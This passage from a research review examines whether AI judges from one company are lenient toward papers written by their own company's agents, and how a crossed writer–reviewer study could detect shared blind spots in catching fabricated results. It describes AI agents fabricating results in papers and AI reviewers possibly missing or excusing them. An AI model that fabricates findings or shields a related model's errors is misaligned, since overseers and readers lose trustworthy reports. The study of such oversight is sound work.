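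Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran several statistical tests for vendor bias. One compared Claude's extra leniency across the three groups (*p* = 0.26), another compared Anthropic's agents with all the others (*p* = 0.16), and a third used the answers to individual questions (*p* = 0.075). None was significant at the usual 0.05 level, but each group had only eight to 13 submissions, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate bias.

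A larger sample wouldn't fully solve the problem. The two judges ran in different software with different restrictions on which files they could open, so a difference between their results might not come from the models. Nobody has determined which judge was right on the 438 answers where they disagreed. Claude might have been too lenient, or GPT-6 Astra might have failed papers over trivial discrepancies.

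The judges also had the same list of questions. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write the first draft of the questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the drafts and task descriptions. Even judges from different companies can both miss a fault that no question covers. Few of the questions were about tracing numbers, so many minor results probably had no question covering them.

### Crossing writers with reviewers

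To test whether a generator and a reviewer share blind spots, researchers need papers written by models from at least two companies and reviewers from the same companies, with every reviewer judging every paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested whether integrity verdicts depend on the judge's vendor when that vendor also makes some of the agents. Their regrading is a first attempt, but it compares the judges' strictness rather than how many known fabrications each caught. *BadScientist* can't be used to test for shared blind spots across companies, because OpenAI made the model that wrote its papers and the three that reviewed them.

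*MLR-Bench* makes a small comparison of this kind, but of review scores rather than detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave Claude's papers higher average soundness scores than Gemini's, Gemini by 0.8 points and Claude by 0.6. Claude therefore rated its own papers no more favourably, relative to Gemini's, than Gemini did. But each model had written only ten papers, so the comparison could have missed a real bias.

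An invented example shows why all the combinations are necessary:

| | Fabrications by company A's model | Fabrications by company B's model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught by company A's reviewer | 50% | 60% |
| Caught by company B's reviewer | 35% | 25% |

Each reviewer catches ten percentage points more of the other company's fabrications than of its own company's, as would happen if generator and reviewer shared blind spots. Company A's reviewer is still the better choice for company A's papers, because it catches 50% of their fabrications and the outside reviewer catches only 35%. A study that used only company A's papers would find that company A's reviewer did better, and might wrongly conclude that there was no shared blind spot.

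Such a study would need nearly 400 fabrications by each company's model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a reviewer catching 50% of one model's fabrications and 60% of the other's. It would need more if many of the fabrications came from the same papers. It would also need machine-written papers with genuine results, to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just flagging everything the other company's model had written.

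Two additions would help identify the cause of any shared misses. First, researchers could have a third company's model rewrite all the papers in the same style without changing the results. If the ten-point gap disappeared, the reviewers had probably been responding to familiar prose. Second, researchers could give the reviewers the code and logs for half the papers. If both reviewers then caught fabrications that both had missed in the manuscripts alone, the lack of those files would be the more likely explanation.
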